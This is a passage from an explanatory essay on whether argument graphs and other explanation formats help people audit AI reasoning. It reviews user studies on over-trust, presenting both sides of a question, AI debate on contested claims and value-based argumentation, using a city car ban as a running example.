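A study of Bayesian networks, another kind of diagram, suggests what a lesson might achieve. In these networks, an arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that smoking affects the probability of cancer. For *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) taught the basics to 124 people, all of whom had completed at least a technical or community college, then gave them a five-question quiz. Half got everything right and another 29% made one mistake, but only 65% could identify an example of a node, the basic unit of the diagram. The whole session took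 a median of 31 minutes, far less than a mapping course but far more than 100 seconds.

### Showing only part of the graph

A program could also ask less of readers by showing them only the arguments that explain a verdict. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, define several ways to select them. An argument is relevant to another if it attacks or defends it, directly or through a chain of attacks, and doesn't attack itself. From the relevant arguments, the program can then choose:

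- a minimal explanation, which contains no smaller explanation;
- a sufficient one, whose arguments are enough to produce the verdict without any others;
- the necessary arguments, without which the verdict would never occur.

In the original car ban graph, all three give the same short answer: C stands because B defends it against A, its only attacker. They leave out S because it neither attacks nor defends anything.

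The three can also differ. Suppose the model adds a second report, D, which also attacks A but doesn't conflict with B. Either report is sufficient for rejecting A, so neither is necessary. A minimal explanation might therefore cite only B: "The worry about shops fails because trade in comparable cities did not fall." A shopkeeper who then discredits B would expect the worry to stand again, but D still defeats it. The shopkeeper can't tell from the short explanation alone whether the verdict has other grounds.

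Necessity can be more useful when a program records the premises inside each argument. If B and D both rely on figures from one statistics office, those figures are necessary for rejecting A even though neither report is, so an auditor should check the figures first. Borg and Bex apply their definitions to a realistic example based on a system used by the Netherlands Police. In that example, necessity and sufficiency help reduce an explanation to its core reasons.

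Two studies bear on whether people explain verdicts this way themselves. In *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, Scheffers (2023) asked 127 participants to explain why arguments were accepted. They preferred small explanations of direct defenders, which are arguments that attack an attacker of the argument being explained. Scheffers cautions that the difficulty of the task may have affected this result. *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (2024), a conference paper from the same university, compared people's selections with two formal definitions that require a path of attacks between the arguments in an explanation. Both definitions proved cognitively plausible.

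But an explanation that works well in conversation can be a poor basis for an audit. Suppose somebody objects to B because the comparable cities had better trains, and somebody else replies that this city's trains are just as good. B survives and still defends C directly, so an explanation of the kind people prefer would mention only B. It would leave out the exchange about trains, which a local resident may be especially well placed to judge.

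### Putting the graph into words

Readers who get an explanation in sentences don't need to interpret arrows. Babakov and colleagues tested this with predictions about car accidents. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants first saw the prediction alone, then with two lines of reasoning, each drawn on the network and written out in words.

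The researchers dropped 25 people who scored below four on the quiz. Most of the remaining 88 found the explained reasoning clear and said that it increased their trust in the prediction. These ratings therefore come only from readers who had understood the lesson, and they don't measure whether the prediction deserved that trust.

The written comments are more informative about auditing. Some people asked where the starting probabilities came from, and readers should ask the same about base scores. Others asked why the program had selected these lines of reasoning rather than others. Several noticed that the changes described in the text didn't match the numbers in the diagram. This was partly because the diagram showed the combined effect of all the evidence, while each text followed one line of reasoning. They could spot the mismatch only because they had both the text and the diagram.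 A reader who has only the text can't check how large a "weak" effect is.

Experts may find verbal explanations clear and still not want to use them. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians to judge explanations for ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were epileptic seizures, fainting and psychogenic seizures. For each patient, the physicians read three arguments built from templates:

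- one named two features that made the diagnosis likely;
- one described how the features would have to differ for another diagnosis to be likely;
- one gave reasons for ruling out the other diagnoses.

The physicians found all three kinds at least moderately comprehensible and rated the first kind the clearest and most plausible. They rated completeness lower. Most wouldn't have used a similar explanation with a colleague, although their own explanations also often listed symptoms or ruled out alternatives. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also objected to getting the same kinds of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous.

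Explanations in words can also hide which features a system relied on. To build the first kind of explanation, the researchers used a standard method to estimate which two features had most influenced the prediction. If medical experts hadn't listed one of those features as relevant to that diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that the experts had listed. This probably made the explanations seem more sensible, but it also meant that physicians couldn't tell from them whether the system had relied on something medically irrelevant, which is the kind of error an auditor would want to find.

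These arguments came from a Bayesian network, not an argumentation framework, and eight physicians are too few for precise comparisons. The study also didn't test whether the physicians could recognise a wrong explanation.

Readers' sense of effort isn't a reliable guide to which format works better. In *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023), 25 postgraduates read one debate as text and then another as a graph. They reported a lower workload with the graph (48 out of 100, compared with 64) but took longer over it (a median of about 13 minutes, compared with 11). They didn't remember significantly more with the graph, and how much they changed their positions didn't differ significantly between formats. Some of the extra time may have gone on ratings, because students gave two ratings for every claim in the graph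 but only one overall rating for the text. Everyone also read the text first, so practice could have made the graph feel easier.

Graphs and text may work together. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026), 24 people could freely consult a graph, a direct explanation and a story about an AI system's output. They used the graph to understand the overall structure and turned to text when they were unsure about a detail. The graphs didn't represent arguments for and against a claim, but the same arrangement would suit the car ban example. A plain sentence would appear when a reader selects an arrow.

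### Asking questions, or asking an expert

Dialogue lets readers see one argument at a time. *Computational argumentation*, a collection edited by Kakas, Michael and Dietz (2024), describes EQRbot, a chatbot that gives argument-based explanations. A resident could ask such a program why the worry about shops doesn't count, get B in reply, object to B, and so on.

Grounded semantics suits this format because it can be stated as rules for a discussion. One side defends an argument, the other raises objections, and the defender may not repeat a point. In a finite graph, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when its defender can always win. In the graph with two contradictory reports, the critic answers C with A, and the defender replies with B. The critic then raises D. Only B attacks D, and the defender has already used it, so the defence fails. A resident who follows this exchange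 doesn't need to learn the definition of an extension to see why C isn't accepted.

In a dialogue, however, readers can't check arguments they never ask about. A cyclist who likes the ban may question the claim about lost trade at length and never ask what supports the claim about clean air. If a language model phrases the replies, the reader also can't tell whether those replies match the graph.

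Residents could avoid the formalism by leaving the graph to a trained intermediary, such as a council officer. They would then have to trust that person to read it correctly and to report every argument that matters to them. People with the right training may be hard to find. The physicians in the diagnosis study rated their experience with seizures at 4 out of 5 on average, but their experience with AI at only 1.7. An officer who reads graphs well might know too little about local shops to notice a false statistic about them.

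### Should everyone learn to read the same graph?

Vesic and colleagues argue for giving the public access to graphs. They imagine people debating online whether to build a swimming pool, a park or a railway station, and expect a more insightful discussion if everyone can see a graph of it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because students rated arguments instead of discussing them, but there is a good argument for it without the ratings.

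A shopkeeper and a cyclist who each get a short explanation may get different ones. The shopkeeper might read that trade didn't fall in comparable cities, and the cyclist that it rose. They could then argue without noticing that they had read different explanations. With a shared graph, the shopkeeper can point to the arrow from B to A and say either that B is false or that it is true but doesn't answer the worry. The cyclist can dispute that exact point, and both can see what happens to the verdict if one of them is right.

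A shared graph could, however, limit auditing to people who can read it. About a quarter of a group of master's students chose the wrong graph straight after a lesson, and a fifth of Babakov and colleagues' participants scored below four out of five on a quiz about the basics. The objection about getting home after a night shift is most likely to come from somebody who works nights. If the council accepts objections only as arguments with a target and a base score, that person may never raise it. Anyone can understand and answer the plain sentence "The last bus leaves before my shift ends".

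Prose also favours people with training, as defenders of graphs can point out, since lawyers and lobbyists write it better than most residents. But a resident who writes badly can still make a point that others understand, while one who draws an arrow in the wrong direction makes a different point from the one they intended.

Vesic and colleagues leave open who would supply the graph and how to ensure it is correct. These questions matter even if everyone can read the graph, because whoever draws it decides which objections it contains.

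Not every reader needs to know all four things on the list. A program can state beside each base score who or what chose it. It can also run several semantics and report whether they agree, so residents can see whether the verdict depends on which one is used without having to study them. People who want to dispute the graph directly need to understand arrows and defeated attackers, and a short lesson with a control question seems a reasonable way to teach this. Everyone else could submit objections in ordinary language. Someone with training would add each objection to the graph and show the person who raised it where it went, so that person would have only one arrow to check.

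## Do argument graphs help people catch an AI's mistakes?

The students who rated arguments about a painter's wives and the tennis association had no AI answer to accept or reject. To test whether graphs help people catch mistakes, researchers have to show them AI reasoning that is sometimes wrong and record whether they accept it. Wang and colleagues did this with *Graphionale*, in the most direct test of argument maps so far.

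### Measuring over-trust and under-trust

They calculated three rates from people's final answers:

over-trust = wrong AI answers followed / all wrong AI answers,
under-trust = right AI answers rejected / all right AI answers,
error correction = wrong AI answers replaced with the right one / all wrong AI answers.

Accuracy alone would not distinguish over-trust from under-trust. Ten of the 15 explanations in the experiment defended right answers, and five defended wrong ones. Someone who always agreed with the AI would get two-thirds of the puzzles right, with 100% over-trust and no under-trust, while someone who never agreed would have no over-trust and 100% under-trust. Error correction is harder than avoiding over-trust, because a reader who sees that the AI is wrong may still choose another wrong answer.

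### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

The text and the graph for each puzzle came from the same argument map. The text version had headings and bullet points, like many chatbot answers. In the graph, colours and line styles distinguished support from objections, and readers could open or close branches. Each of the 204 participants saw only one version and one kind of puzzle, verbal or visual. One verbal puzzle involved working out when somebody could have gone to the park, given where that person was at other times. The visual puzzles involved completing a pattern of shapes.

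Participants gave a first answer, read the explanation and then gave a final answer. There were real faults to find in the wrong explanations. When two coders checked 60 maps that defended wrong answers, they found that half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, 43% contained false evidence and 17% left out an important constraint. Maps that defended right answers almost never had these faults. (A reader can notice a missing constraint here because the puzzle states them all, whereas a graph of a public dispute gives no sign of a missing argument.)

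The table shows how the graph group differed from the text group. The first three rows are in percentage points, and satisfaction is on a seven-point scale.

| | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles only | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | −19.9 | No significant difference |
| Under-trust | No significant difference | No significant difference | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
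| Satisfaction | −0.76 | Not measured separately | +0.74 |

Graphs modestly helped people catch mistakes on verbal puzzles. Four of the hard verbal puzzles came with wrong explanations, and graph readers followed about 0.8 fewer of these on average, a fall of 20 percentage points. With graphs, people also correctly accepted or rejected the AI's answer more often across all the hard verbal puzzles, but the increase of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant.

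Wang and colleagues found that graphs didn't help on easy verbal puzzles, and conclude that they help only when the reasoning is demanding enough. But only one easy puzzle came with a wrong explanation, so the evidence about easy puzzles is weak.

### Why graphs did harm on visual puzzles

Graph readers did worse on both easy and hard visual puzzles. They rejected more of the AI's right answers and corrected fewer of its wrong ones, but they didn't follow significantly more wrong ones. This suggests that the graphs made the puzzles harder to solve more than they made the AI persuasive. Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the graph describes shapes in words, so readers have to keep matching phrases to the picture. Participants asked for marks on the picture itself. Graph readers also spent less time on each visual puzzle (28.2 seconds versus 36.7), perhaps because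 the tidy steps made them feel they had understood.

The graph group may also have been worse at these puzzles from the start, by chance. Wang and colleagues compared final answers without adjusting for the first ones, and the two groups had only 51 and 46 people. First answers matter here because *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, among 27 people working on similar visual puzzles, those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after adjustment for whether the AI was right. Still, because people were randomly assigned to the groups, chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 23 points.

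Most arguments about a car ban are verbal, so the verbal result is more relevant. But if a claim depends on a street plan, such as a claim about which bus stops fall inside the closed area, readers would probably do better with the plan than with a box describing it.

### Readers preferred the less helpful format

On verbal puzzles, people given graphs made fewer mistakes than people given text, but found their format more demanding, less usable and less satisfying. On visual puzzles, graph readers did worse but found their explanations more engaging and helpful. Choosing a format by user ratings would have led to worse performance on both kinds of puzzle.

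Comments from graph readers help explain the low ratings on verbal puzzles. "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," wrote one, who then stopped trusting the AI. Nearly 23% of graph readers on verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, compared with 6% on visual ones. A tool that reveals errors will probably always disappoint some people who hoped for reliable answers. Their disappointment is useful if it makes them check the next answer, but not if it makes them reject that answer without reading it.

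### Who benefited from the graphs?

Before the puzzles, participants rated four statements about whether they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. One statement was "I would prefer complex to simple problems." On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-trust by 19.5 points among people who scored high on this trait and made no reliable difference among the rest.

Across both kinds of puzzle, the higher people scored as keen thinkers, the more the graphs reduced their over-trust and increased their under-trust. The graphs may have made these readers more critical of everything, including sound answers, rather than simply better at judging. Wang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a city that publishes an argument graph about its car ban may mostly help residents who already like working through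 arguments.

### Crowded boxes and confusing lines

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues tried a simpler design on ten coworkers, all of whom used language models daily. Several found it hard to use. Reading boxes that contained full sentences felt like reading the text again. One person called the graph messy and couldn't tell what the lines meant, and another complained about having to keep dragging the view around. Participants asked for short phrases, colours that separate support from objections, and branches that stay closed until needed. One suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five boxes in each.

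The final design followed much of this advice, but 17.5% of the people who read graphs for verbal puzzles still complained about the branching. An ArgLLM graph at depth 2 stays within the suggested number of layers, but at the maximum settings in ArgLLM-App its lowest layer would have 64 boxes.

Diagrams of an AI's reasoning get harder to read as the reasoning gets longer. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, which diagrams reasoning that runs from dozens of steps to over a hundred. It also searches the web to check factual claims, uses a logic program to check whether each step follows from earlier ones, and flags the steps that fail. The 16 users interviewed thought ReasonDiag helped them locate errors, but complained that dense, crossing lines hid the structure. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the interviews whether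 the diagram or the flags helped more.

The flags would also be less useful in a public dispute. ReasonDiag flags a claim as a factual error if the sources it finds conflict or if it finds none, and leaves the user to decide. Sources conflict on many claims in a debate like the one over the car ban, so a user might still have to review much of the graph.

### Finding the faulty step in a sum

A study of school arithmetic found a larger gain for graphs. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps, all presented in the same one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained an error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. Students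 judged whether each solution was right and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step.

| Format | Correct judgments of the solution | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

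The graph beat plain text by 19 points at locating the faulty step, but only about six of those points can be attributed to the drawing. Interactive text, which had no drawing, beat plain text by 13 points. Like the other two interactive formats, it put a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and let readers step through the reasoning with buttons. The three interactive formats showed no statistically significant differences in how well readers judged whether a solution was right.

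The scores in the first column are also hard to interpret. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. Locating the wrong step is a better measure, because students can't do it just by calling every solution wrong. With only one correct solution per student, the study provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance as a limitation, but thought that a balanced set of 18 solutions would tire participants. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, step location and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The separate comparisons with plain text do have different values, and they favour the interactive formats on both accuracy and step location.

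These graphs show calculations rather than arguments. Their boxes contain quantities, and the lines between them represent operations. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten six-inch tiles wide. In its graph, 10 tiles and 6 inches are connected by multiplication to the resulting width of 60 inches, and a student can check that step by redoing the multiplication. The arrow from B (trade held up in comparable cities) to A (shops would lose customers) instead represents a judgment that B counts against A, which can't be checked by calculation. The study therefore gives good reason to break up and highlight reasoning, and some reason to draw it, but it didn't test whether people can assess attacks and supports.

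### Reasons on both sides, without a graph

An argument graph usually contains objections as well as supporting reasons, and the objections might help readers even without the graph. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with plain text in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online to judge an AI's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but close enough to their schooling that they could follow an explanation. A resident reading about retail statistics is in a similar position.

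Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's full written working, a summary of that working, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
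|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

"Wrong answers accepted" is the same measure as over-trust. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it also depends on how often the AI errs. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, and readers of two-sided explanations had still accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, their false trust would have been about 7% instead of 40.9%.

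The last two columns apply a standard method for separating people's ability to tell right from wrong answers from their general readiness to say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it in an experiment on AI advice. If H is the share of right answers that people accept, F is the share of wrong ones, and Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F),
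c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A d′ of 0 means that people accept right and wrong answers equally often, and a negative c means that they lean towards accepting.

The two-sided explanation had the lowest rates of false trust and of wrong answers accepted. But Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that it was the only one that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full working were just as accurate overall (60.4%) and had a slightly higher d′. However, the full working also made people more willing to accept any answer, while the two-sided explanation barely changed that tendency. The two-sided explanation is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

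The gain from showing arguments on both sides is small and uncertain. Participants accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they saw these arguments, compared with 54.2% when they saw no explanation. In the paper's regressions, two-sided explanations did better than one-sided ones or none. But on problems that participants said they couldn't solve at all, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full working and 56.7% with arguments on both sides. The two-sided explanation did best when participants thought they might solve the problem given more time, so it may help mainly those who know enough to weigh the two sides.

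Two other studies suggest similar limits for written explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) recommends further tests of cases for and against a claim, but predicts that they will reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, people who read explanations of law-school reasoning questions answered 72.5% correctly, while those who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% correctly. Even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

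Participants again liked a misleading format. The one-sided argument led them to accept the most wrong answers, yet they rated it helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation. The two-sided explanation came second, at 72.4%.

Designers of argument graphs have reason to include objections, however they display them. An ArgLLM produces an argument on each side, so its output might reduce over-trust even as two short paragraphs. Palod and colleagues didn't test a graph, so their study doesn't show whether drawing the two sides would help further. Wang and colleagues' result on verbal puzzles suggests that it could, because they kept the content the same in both versions.

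### A diagram that made errors easier to believe

Diagrams can also make people less careful. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 data and AI practitioners use LinkQ, a program that answers questions by having a language model write queries to a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as relations between things). To help users check the model's work, LinkQ shows one diagram of the query and another that highlights the system's current stage, such as searching for data or writing the query.

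Li and colleagues chose some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. They warned every participant about errors, demonstrated one, and put caution icons next to text from the language model. Some participants still found reasons to accept wrong answers. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant thought the film was older but wondered whether its recent sequel explained the result. Another accepted the answer that Google Chrome had no known vulnerabilities because it "probably has a lot of support".

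The state diagram was the participants' favourite feature. Li and colleagues think it was also most likely the main cause of over-trust, because seeing the system move through sensible stages persuaded people that it was doing each one correctly. The query diagram had a similar effect on experts. One expert checked that the query looked right and was certain of the answer before running it.

The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these people would have believed the same answers from a plain chat window. They also gave other reasons for trusting LinkQ, including that its facts came from a database. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to argument graphs with computed strengths. When a user moves a slider and the claim's score changes at once, this shows only that the formula works, but the user could easily take it as a sign that the arguments are sound.

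Half of the participants checked answers by following links to the underlying database entries. This tests a fact more directly than inspecting a diagram does, and argument graphs could provide such links for every claim.

### What each study varied

These studies bear on different ingredients of an argumentation framework:

| Study | Separate claims | Drawing | Computed verdict | Other differences |
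|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | In both versions | Varied | None | Shorter wording in the graph, branches that open and close |
| Zhou and colleagues | Steps in all formats | Varied | None | Colours, problem summary and step-by-step controls in three formats |
| Palod and colleagues | Not varied separately | None | None | Reasons for the answer, or for and against |
| Li and colleagues | No comparison | No comparison | None | None, since everyone used the same system |
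| Chen and colleagues | No comparison | No comparison | None | None, since everyone used the same system |

Only the first two studies compared a drawing with text, and only Wang and colleagues used support and objection links. Their text version already separated the claims, so the drop in over-trust is evidence that the drawing helped, or that the shorter wording and closed branches that came with it did. All the comparisons used questions with known answers, which the car ban question doesn't have.

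None of the five studies displayed a verdict computed from attacks and supports, so none tested the effect of showing one. Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether Glassbox's maps help people detect planted errors. They could isolate the effect of the calculation by hiding the strengths from one group.

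## What changes when there is no agreed answer?

The puzzles and sums in those experiments had right answers, so researchers could count how often people accepted a wrong one. They can't do this for the car ban. The closest evidence comes from claims that people strongly disagree about but researchers can still mark as true or false.

### Two AI advisers or one

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people in the United States to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half held sceptical ones. These general views weren't enough to determine whether a particular claim was true. Someone who believes masks work, for example, could still be wrong about whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

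Judges gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, spent three rounds with AI advisers, and then answered again. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the other condition, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. The advisers cited sources, and judges could question them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the three rounds.

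| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, not statistically significant), but those figures compare final accuracy after a debate with final accuracy after a single adviser. The mainstream figure is larger because the single adviser made those judges less accurate.

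After a debate, judges also had a better sense of when they were right than after hearing from a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, and lower is better. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did with a single adviser.

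The comparison is harsh on the single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and about 37% where it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would be right more often than with a debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is the safer choice when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

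Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on little-known topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They ran five experiments with 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but didn't improve after a conversation with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50%, and many participants were still wrong after a debate.

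Both studies support giving readers the case on each side, as Palod and colleagues' experiment did. But the judges read ordinary text, without a graph or computed verdict, and every claim had an answer on record. Experts had labelled the COVID-19 claims, for instance, after checking them against journal articles. Researchers could test people's judgments of A (shops would lose customers) or B (trade held up elsewhere) in the same way, but not their judgments of C (the recommendation to close the centre).

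### Splitting the question leaves the hard part

Research on AI debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Methods in this field usually assume that a question has a correct answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, has two AI advisers and a judge, and defines each one's ability by how often its initial answer is correct. It also assumes that if the advisers eventually agree, the judge will almost always accept their answer. But two advisers may agree about the car ban simply because they share the same priorities.

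Many of these methods split a difficult question into smaller ones, as an argument graph does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of the smaller questions may still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. It argues that splitting is useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. For the car ban, "Did trade fall in comparable cities?" is easier to judge than the whole question. "How much lost trade is cleaner air worth?" probably isn't, because it restates the original disagreement.

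### Ranking clean air and trade

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) proposed a way to represent such disagreements. In its tax example, two people can agree that higher taxes would promote equality, that lower taxes would promote enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good, but still want different tax rates because they rank the two values differently.

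He adds three elements to Dung's framework:

VAF = (AR, attacks, V, val, P).

V is a set of values, val assigns one of them to each argument, and P is a set of audiences. An audience is anyone who ranks the values in a particular order. If v ≻ₚ w means that audience p prefers v to w, then x *defeats* y for p when

(x, y) ∈ attacks, and not val(y) ≻ₚ val(x).

An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, and Dung's semantics apply to the attacks that remain.

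Suppose the council finds that the reports behind B were faulty and withdraws B. A is now an unanswered objection to C. The framework has no support relation, so the point about pollution becomes part of C, which now says that the city should close its centre because this would cut pollution. C's value is clean air, and A's value is trade.

| Audience | Does A defeat C? | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
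| Puts clean air first | No | A and C |
| Puts trade first | Yes | A only |
| Has no preference | Yes | A only |

The audience that puts clean air first accepts both arguments. A cyclist can agree that shops would lose customers and still favour the ban. People often think about such trade-offs this way, but Dung's original framework doesn't allow anyone to accept an argument together with its attacker.

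The last row matters for software because if a program never asks residents to rank the values, every attack succeeds, and the default favours whoever raises objections.

Some arguments are accepted however an audience ranks the values. Bench-Capon discusses Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. An objector says that this violates her property rights. Someone replies that it doesn't if Hal compensates her, and someone else answers that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay. Audiences that put life first and audiences that put property first both accept that Hal may take the insulin, and they differ only over whether he must pay. Without the values, Dung's rules would reject Hal's justification, so in this case the agreement appears only when values are added.

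Bench-Capon calls arguments that every audience accepts "objectively acceptable", and those that only some accept "subjectively acceptable". With B withdrawn, A is objectively acceptable and C is subjectively acceptable. An objectively acceptable argument such as A could still be false.

He treats facts as a special value that every audience must rank first, because nobody can rationally reject a fact by preferring something else. If the council restored B and labelled it a fact, B would defeat A for everyone, and both audiences would accept the ban. But A is also a prediction about facts. If a model labelled it "fact" instead of "trade", A would defeat C even for people who put clean air first, and their reasonable position would count as a mistake.

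The opposite error is to present a settled fact as a matter of priorities. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that AI systems can show false balance on settled questions, and that two models may both rate an answer as balanced when an expert would not. Asking another model to check the labels is therefore only a partial solution.

The choice of how to rank values can also decide most of a dispute in advance. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) applies the method to a customer's claim for a full refund, ranking values by what courts typically prioritise. Customer protection comes first, so readers can see which side is favoured before considering all the arguments. An auditor who only checks each argument therefore misses the most important step, which is to question the ranking.

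Rankings also ignore how much a policy affects each value. Someone who puts clean air first must support the ban even if it would barely improve the air and half the shops would close. Yin and colleagues use link weights, which allow for degrees, but a resident then has to justify a number instead of a ranking.

### What a single score hides

With B withdrawn, DF-QuAD gives C a score of 0.45, and the verdict is against the ban. This score doesn't represent either resident's view. Suppose the cyclist weights the link from A to C at 0.5, and the shopkeeper weights the link from S to C at 0.4. C then scores 0.65 for the cyclist and 0.24 for the shopkeeper. The average is 0.445, almost the same as the unweighted score. A council that saw only this average might think residents were mildly against the ban, when they were sharply divided.

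Letting a model choose the main claim's base score often made ArgLLMs more accurate on factual questions, but on a contested question it would add the model's own opinion to the calculation. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine leading models of the time on 107 debatable issues in the United States. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments. Models also disagreed with each other on issues such as mandatory school uniforms. A neutral base score of 0.5 is therefore easier to defend for contested questions.

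A semantics that returns several extensions hides less, because it shows each coherent position. But with B withdrawn, the graph has no cycle, so there is only one extension. Even when there are several, preferred semantics allows either side of a dilemma but gives no reason to choose one, according to *Value-based Argumentation*, a later survey. A value ranking gives a reason, which an opponent can dispute.

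In their paper on evaluative AI, Yin and colleagues propose that a system should present several options instead of one recommendation, give the evidence for and against each, and rank them without treating the ranking as a final decision. The council could then compare a full closure with a weekend closure or a charge for driving in the centre. This is probably more useful than a verdict on one proposal, but the ranking still depends on somebody's weights. To show the disagreement, the program would have to produce separate rankings for the cyclist and the shopkeeper.

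### What would count as a good audit?

Two residents may audit the same answer well and still disagree about the ban. Researchers therefore need measures of audit quality that don't depend on the conclusion, and four seem possible.

The most direct test is to plant errors in the parts of the answer that researchers can verify. They could change a figure in B, reverse its arrow, or give a rumour a base score of 0.9, then count how many errors people find and how often they flag sound material. They should plant equal numbers of errors in arguments for and against the ban and, as Rahman and colleagues did, recruit people with known opinions. If cyclists find most of the errors in A but few of those in S, that would be evidence of one-sided checking.

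However, researchers can plant only errors they can define. They can't plant a wrong ranking of clean air and trade, because neither ranking is wrong. They may also count a reasonable objection as a false alarm, such as when a shopkeeper flags an accurate statistic because it comes from cities with better trains. And planted errors may be easier to spot than the subtle omissions models make on their own, such as leaving out the night-shift workers.

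Researchers could also ask people to predict what an edit will do. The formula gives the correct prediction, even though the question about the ban has no agreed answer. For example, they could ask what happens to C and S if B returns with a score of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, C rises and S stays the same.

Somebody who answers correctly understands the graph, which they need to do to challenge it. But they could make perfect predictions about a graph even if every argument in it were false. The measure also favours people who like formal puzzles, and guesses would often be right because there are only three possible answers (up, down or no change).

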